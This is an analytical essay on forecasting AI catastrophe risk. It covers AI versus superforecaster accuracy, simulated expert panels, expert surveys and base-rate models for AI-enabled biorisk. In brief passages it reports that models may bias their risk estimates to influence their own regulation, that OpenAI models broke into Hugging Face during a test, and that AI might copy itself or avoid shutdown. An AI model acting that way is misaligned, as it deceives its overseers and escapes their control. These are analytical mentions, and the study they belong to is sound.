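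Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi AI's system, the leading one, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

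"Parity" here means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude that two forecasters differ, so a real difference could exist even though the test did not detect one.

The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. To compare the two groups, the institute estimates how hard each question is. According to *The copier line*, its estimate for a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The human results cover 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, and the market questions count for half of the overall score. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time,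 and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, collected more objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One is that with several AI systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. This objection became weaker in July, when 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in early results on dataset questions. Another is that scores on many questions depend more on access to data than on judgement. The institute largely agrees about the dataset questions, and considers the market questions a better test in some ways. Superforecasters had earlier led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

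AI systems have also competed directly with people. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

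The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Nobody has yet tested AI forecasters rigorously over several years. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the startups, calls such tournament results "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

According to the same article, AI's main advantage is speed, which lets it base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. An AI forecast has probably taken the base rate into account already, so an official who combines the two may count the base rate twice. The advantage should also be smaller for new hazards with few past cases to look up. AI forecasters' success on market questions, which often concern one-off events, is some evidence that they can manage without close precedents, though even an unusual election has far more precedents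 than an AI catastrophe.

### Using AI forecasts in policy

Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, discussed forecasting and AI at a Harvard conference in June 2026, the month before the institute announced parity. He was joined by Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, and Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Tetlock said it was strange to put so much effort into improving human judgement of probabilities when AI might soon equal or surpass the best people. He also complained that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He argued that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers because being wrong could damage their reputations.

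Karger wanted researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature. Many of those questions are conditional. The official in the DNA example needs to know how likely an epidemic is if companies must screen their orders, and how likely it is if they don't have to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog's author that AI systems were probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

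Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official about a policy's effect. Governments might introduce screening because a threat has appeared. Epidemics could then be more likely in years with screening, even though screening reduces the risk. The official needs an estimate of the policy's effect, which is harder to check against outcomes.

Kayyem, speaking about disasters already under way, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids, so 4,000 deaths count as a success if there could have been 100,000. An official can use this standard without knowing exactly how likely a disaster is, although the probability still matters when deciding how much to spend on preparations. Kayyem was happy for predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", but wanted a person to judge and take responsibility before anyone acts. This would not prevent all misuse of AI forecasts,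 because the responsible official may still accept a forecast without question.

### Why a good record says little about rare disasters

Suppose one AI forecaster gives every event in a set a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, and the true rate is 1%. For the $1 billion measure, this is the difference between buying it and rejecting it. The official can compare the forecasters by dividing the probability that the first gave to each outcome by the probability that the second gave to it:

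event happens: 0.01/0.001 = 10

event does not happen: 0.99/0.999 = 0.991

If the questions are independent, these ratios multiply. It is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are 2.303 and −0.00905. The event happens in 1% of questions, so the average evidence from one question is:

0.01 × 2.303 + 0.99 × (−0.00905) = 0.01407

Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster correspond to a logarithm of 2.996. The number of questions needed on average is therefore:

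2.996/0.01407 = 213

Luck still matters a great deal after 213 questions. The most likely number of events is two, which gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of the correct forecaster. But there is about a 12% chance of no events, which gives odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the wrong one. If the true rate is 0.1% instead, it takes about 445 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster.

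Asking each year whether AI will cause a catastrophe produces only one outcome a year, so collecting 213 outcomes would take 213 years. Asking separately about 213 companies would not help much if the companies all use the same few AI models, because their failures would not be independent.

The superforecasters' 57 market questions would be far too few to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 0.1%, even if every question had concerned a 1% risk. On average, the results would favour the better forecaster by only about 2 to 1. Leaderboard scores also reveal little about accuracy on small probabilities. If the true rate is 1%, saying 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large. Small tournaments are unreliable for ordinary questions too. *Evaluating LLMs on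 Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions.

AI forecasters could at least build a track record on other rare events more cheaply than people can. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, another startup, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At those prices, 213 human forecasts would cost over $2 million. A good record on several hundred rare events would show that an AI system can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance when it has precedents to work from. The official would still have to decide how far that skill applies to a hazard with no precedent.

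### Language models as simulated experts

Some researchers use language models to estimate the numbers in a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, first sought estimates from human experts for a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. The researchers wanted nine such models, which require thousands of estimates, so they also tried using language models to simulate experts.

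The procedure is based on Murray and colleagues' earlier general method. The researchers give a language model a hacking exercise and ask what else an AI system able to solve it could do. They then ask how much such a system would help with one step of a real attack. They instruct the model to consider a range of answers, check itself for overconfidence and compare its estimate with what is realistic. The model does this five times, each time in the role of a different specialist, and the researchers average the answers. For the nine cyber models, a human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

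Before using the method widely, Murray and colleagues checked whether the simulated experts could tell which exercises were harder, and whether they predicted more danger from AI systems that could solve those exercises. They also checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction when the attacker's skill and the victim's defences changed, and compared the results with two groups of human experts. The simulated experts passed the first three checks and agreed closely with one of the two human groups.

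On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups agreed much less on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, which the simulated experts often estimated lower, by up to 70%. If three estimates are each 70% lower and are multiplied together, the result is only 2.7% as large. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

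In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' figures implied that current AI reduces the risk. This was partly because they thought AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and partly because they often replaced a wide, lopsided range of possible losses with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowered the average. Replacing the range this way would be a serious fault in an estimate of catastrophe, where most of the expected harm may come from a few very bad outcomes.

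Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. (Fritz also worked on the cyber models.) They hid an AI system's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from other systems' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The estimates became much worse when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the systems and tasks, so the panels had evidently used them. On one of the three sets of tasks, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had been shown. Anyone estimating the danger from a new and more capable AI system is in the same position.

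Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts using panels simulated by language models. In a study about AI and malware, the estimates of two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's were within 5 points of one panel's. In a study about melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'. The two language models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

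Simulated panels also tend to be overconfident. Panellists' plausible ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers from the same language model in different roles differed by 2.4 points, but the gap fell to 0.5 points after the panellists saw a summary of one another's views. Answers from different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An official should therefore treat five simulated experts from one language model as little more than a single source, and compare several models' first answers to judge how uncertain the estimates are.

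Simulated panels do have a practical advantage, since researchers can easily question them again. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts misread a question about the size of ransom payments and multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning and reworded the question. When they ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

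None of these checks compares an estimate of catastrophe with actual outcomes. Jackson and colleagues point out that flood models can be compared with flood records, but the disasters AI risk models describe have not occurred. They also consider it circular to ask language models how dangerous language models are. A more capable system may recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate or release systems like itself, and its estimates could then be biased in ways that are hard to detect without outside evidence. Jackson and colleagues would still use simulated experts because human experts are scarce, but only with human experts overseeing them.

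## What expert panels say and how accurate they have been

Experts disagree widely about the probability of AI catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Panel organisers try to improve on individual opinions by asking many people and combining their answers. One large panel's early forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

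### From many opinions to one number

In a survey, people answer once, on their own, and the organiser reports an average. Readers who see only the average don't learn how much the respondents disagreed.

In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons after each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 specialists. They argue that the method removes disagreements caused by misread definitions while keeping genuine ones visible, and that it reduces the influence of conformity and status. Answers may still converge because people dislike being outliers, so a narrower range in the last round doesn't prove that the panellists learned anything.

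Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which gives participants a reason to say what they believe. This works for questions that have answers within a few years. Organisers can't reward a correct prediction of human extinction, so they may instead reward participants for predicting what the others will say. A forecaster can win that prize by knowing the group's opinion, even if the group is wrong.

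The combined estimate also depends on the method of averaging. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) collected six probabilities under the heading "AI" in a list of possible precursors of existential risk: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. It reports a combined figure of 9.7%, which matches the result of averaging the log odds. The median is 13% and the ordinary average is 17.3%. Any single figure obscures the disagreement among the six people, two of whom gave 2% or less and two 35% or more.

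A median forecast can hide both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in which experts answer new questions about AI in repeated waves. Each source accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological threats. Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then joined groups that mixed the two, and finally read what other groups had said. They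 could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it also tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive arguments and predicted others' forecasts well.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The final medians include these:

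| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups disagreed least about ordinary pathogens, for which there are centuries of records. Astral Codex Ten estimates from those records that a plague of this size has about a 20% chance of happening by 2100. Both groups gave estimates well below this base rate, which Astral Codex Ten considers reasonable because medicine has improved. The groups disagreed most about AI, which has no such record. Part of the increase in the ratio between their estimates is probably due to the small probabilities involved, since two people who both think an event very unlikely can easily differ by a factor of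 ten.

Months of discussion did not resolve the groups' disagreement. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He met only a fraction of the participants, and noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI looked like earlier hype.

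Scepticism about progress explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' figure.

Clancy asks whether society should speed up science, given that new biology could help people make dangerous viruses. When he converts the tournament's answers into yearly risks of extinction, the experts' figure is 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, one version of his model counts faster science as harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, and that threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figure. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on which group he trusts, and he leans towards the superforecasters.

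### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Four of these questions concerned progress in AI, which both groups had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
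|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 for each of the four questions. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results reflect the same improvement in language models, so an official should probably treat them as little more than one observation. The questions also concern how fast AI improves, and most participants in both groups already expected human-level AI by 2100.

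The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In all these examples the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

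Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than either of two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An official would expect a base rate to do well under these conditions, but the AI questions show that expecting slow change can be badly wrong when a technology is improving quickly.

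The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast, so an official has good reason to prefer a panel's median to the opinion of one eminent panellist, at least on questions like these. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The institute had also hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about the risks through 2100. These results do not support Clancy's preference for the superforecasters, or the opposite preference. Even a clear difference in accuracy would have been weak evidence, since a good score on ordinary questions is a poor guide to skill with very rare events.

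### Newer estimates

In 2026, the institute asked Murphy and colleagues' panel a similar question. It was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The medians, shown here beside those from 2022, are from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

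| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is ten times higher than in 2022, although about half of the time between 2022 and 2030 has passed. The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half what it was in 2022. These differences do not show that anybody changed their mind, because the institute recruited the later panel separately from the 2022 one. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' figures for 2100 has narrowed from a factor of 5.6 to about 2.

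Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress in AI. They answered in late spring, before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Their estimates of progress can also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task AI would complete, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR, which makes these measurements, added a new model on 8 May, while the survey was still running, so the earliest answers could not take it into account.

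### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The figures of 25% and 0.1% that later writers often quote from this project are the two groups' medians at the start, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%, so the gap shrank from a factor of 250 to about 170. The debate did not cause all of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the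 release of GPT-4.

Both pairs of figures refer to an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is slightly broader than extinction because it includes a collapse that leaves the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The institute chose people for their disagreement, so neither pair shows what experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants.

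The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often wiped out other species. This is the reference class that Freitas-Groff trusts most.

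The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were any use for predicting the future. A model that multiplies a chain of estimates may therefore persuade the concerned participants but not the sceptics, who said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger.

Participants looked for questions whose answers would resolve their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. An official who postponed a decision to wait for such evidence would probably still face the disagreement when it arrived.

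The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people at most mental work by 2100 at around 90%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Some sceptics considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

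### What counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked about much nearer and smaller disasters. They divided AI's dangers into 24 risks, such as fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Panellists considered each risk they knew about and distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" ones.

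Without new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of reaching the catastrophic level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the panel lowered that figure to 12%, but still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards brief, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies, and an official cannot treat the difference between the two sets of estimates as the effect of any particular measure.

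An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, and extinction meant about eight billion.

Losses of the size in the Delphi study are not especially rare. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami in 2011 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017 each did more than $100 billion of damage. Three events in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025 is a rate of 12% a year. The chance of at least one in five years is then:

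1 − 0.88^5 = 47%

The true figure is higher because this list is incomplete and omits Covid-19. Deaths on this scale have also been fairly common. Steinhardt counted about 0.08 disasters a year that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, which would be eight million people today. That rate gives a 34% chance of at least one such disaster in a five-year period, although they have been rarer since about 1960.

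These base rates cover harm from every cause, while the Delphi panel judged harm from AI alone, so they can't confirm the panel's 10% estimate. But they do show that the world regularly suffers this kind of harm, so a 10% chance that a widely used technology will cause it within five years is not an extraordinary claim. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. If losses are counted cumulatively, a harm that costs just over $10 billion a year would pass $50 billion by 2030 even if it got no worse, and it would count as catastrophic if its annual cost doubled.

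The difference in definitions may explain most of the apparent conflict with the tournament. In Steinhardt's pattern, disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. If that held here, raising the threshold from one million to 800 million deaths would divide the probability by 800, reducing the Delphi panel's 10% to 21.5% to roughly 0.01% to 0.03%. The tournament's medians for 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%. This is only a rough check, because the pattern fits smaller disasters poorly and part of the Delphi panel's probability covered financial losses or intangible harm.

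News reports can easily lose the distinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduces the Delphi study to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm, just after quoting computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. The percentages match, but extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the minimum death toll in the Delphi study.

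An official should not add up the probabilities of the 18 risks either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Some of the risks also overlap, so AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under two headings.

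### Surveys and the wording of questions

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey.

In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 16.2%. In the latest survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The increase may come from the wording of the questions rather than from greater concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey used four questions about outcomes of this kind, and the median for one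 of them was already 10%. Unless the two surveys' figures come from the same question, they do not show a trend. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, nearly two years before the results were published.

Some of the questions have no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk and compare it with a base rate. A 5% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance at any time in the future would justify quite different spending today.

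The same surveys show a much larger effect of wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. It is hard to see how machines could be better at every task and yet need another 69 years to be able to do every job. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

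Even a panel's organisers can misread its answers. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel to predict what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute changed the wording after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The two quantities can differ widely, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid, could answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

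### Who answers, and what they have read

About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied. Saeri and colleagues got replies from 20% of the people they could track, but they also let experts put themselves forward. They acknowledge that such people may worry more than experts in general, and that panellists rated only the risks in their own fields, which may be the ones that alarm them most. When everyone on the panel could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, whereas the specialists had ranked it twentieth by severity.

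The median is less sensitive to self-selection than the mean, but only up to a point. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. The mean is 4.8% and the median is 2%. If 100 reply, 40 of them from the worried minority, the mean of the replies is 13.2% but the median is still 2%. If 55 of the replies come from the worried minority, the median jumps to 30%. Real answers are more spread out, so the median would move more gradually.

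Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern that some of the groups they compared were over-represented, but the people who didn't reply may still have different views on extinction from those who did.

Self-selection can produce very high estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They used a question close to one from the 2023 survey, but asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median exaggerates the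 event's effect, because people chose between broad ranges and 61% kept the same one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Field's survey suggests that the disagreement also reflects what people have read. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some thought of future AI as a tool that people can switch off, and tended to say that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Others thought of it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such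 ideas.

Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining these concepts. That may be right, but the survey cannot show that learning about the arguments makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they had probably met many of the same arguments and people. They were also somewhat less familiar with practical machine learning than the other respondents, and a sceptic might consider that gap more relevant than the others' unfamiliarity with safety concepts.

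A simple formula shows how much information a large panel loses when its members have read the same things. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n experts, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 272 experts had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, their average would be about as reliable as that of five independent experts. The Delphi study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how far off they could all be because of shared errors.

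Panels can also borrow from one another. One Samotsvety forecaster explained an estimate by quoting figures from the forecasting platform Metaculus. An official who averages Samotsvety's number with Metaculus's would count some of the same opinions twice. In the institute's project with sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

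### Using a panel's median

If all panellists would support a measure above the same probability of catastrophe, the median shows how a majority would vote. It is less suitable for calculating an expected loss. For that, an official who thinks each panellist is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which was three times the median in the 2023 survey. But self-selection and a few extreme answers can distort the mean more, so it would be sensible to ask for both figures and the spread.

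The disagreement between experts and superforecasters matters for some decisions but not for others. In 2026, their median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.3% and 0.1%, respectively. Spread evenly over the remaining 4.6 years or so, these are about 0.065% and 0.022% a year. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, and the government valued each life at $7 million, the loss would be $231 trillion. A measure that halved one year's risk would then be worth about $75 billion by the experts' estimate and $25 billion by the superforecasters', so the disagreement would affect whether to adopt it only if it cost between those amounts.

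So both groups' figures would justify a $10 billion measure, and neither group's would justify a $100 billion one. The official would have to decide how much weight to give each group only if the measure cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities makes the measure worth about $50 billion, and averaging the log odds makes it worth about $43 billion. The choice of formula matters much less here than it did for a record-based estimate of 0.1% and a panel estimate of 10%, because these two estimates are only a factor of three apart.

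## Models that add the effect of AI to a base rate

When a panel gives a single probability of catastrophe, an official can't tell how much of it depends on what AI systems are able to do. Some researchers therefore estimate the risk without AI first, and then how much a specific, measurable AI ability would change it:

risk with AI = risk without AI × multiplier

The multiplier may be a panel's judgement, or an analyst may calculate it by changing some of the steps in a chain. Either way, researchers can test AI systems for the relevant ability without waiting for a catastrophe.

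The best-developed example is recent and concerns epidemics that people might cause with AI's help. As late as the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no detailed model or empirical analysis of how access to biological information raises the risk across the whole chain of steps leading to harm.

### A panel's estimate with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which implies a multiplier of 5. The institute asked about thirteen possible AI results, and some of the others raised the estimate by a similar amount.

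The absolute increase in risk matters more to a decision than the multiplier. If each life is worth $7 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $700 billion, so an extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk has an expected cost of about $8.4 billion a year. Multiplying a yearly risk of 0.003% by 5 would add only $84 million a year.

The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, gives both the 1.5% and a figure of 0.4% with safeguards, but these come from different scenarios. The effect of the safeguards is the difference between the 0.4% and the panel's 1.25%. The safeguards included screening, protection against jailbreaks, and a requirement that developers keep their leading models closed, so that outsiders can't download and modify them. The panel's headline results include no figure that an official who can't enforce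 this requirement could rely on.

### When the condition has already been met

By April 2025, o3 had matched the virologists, years before most of the panel expected, so the obvious response is to replace 0.3% with 1.5%.

The official should at least stop using 0.3%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the condition will be met has to average over both possibilities:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

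Here q is the probability that AI meets the condition in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. If q is 10%, r is about 0.17%. The 0.3% is then too high if AI doesn't meet the condition and too low if it does. Group medians don't have to satisfy this equation exactly, but each member's own answers should.

Whether 1.5% is the right replacement depends on why the panel was surprised. If AI systems are more capable than the experts thought, 1.5% is right or may even be too low. If the test is a poorer measure of dangerous ability than they thought, 1.5% is too high, because the experts probably imagined that an AI that passed would be impressive in many other ways too.

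There is some evidence that other forecasters did not move to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began their study after August 2025, at least four months after o3's result, and their 77 respondents still gave a median of 0.3%. These respondents were different people answering a slightly different question, and some may not have known about o3.

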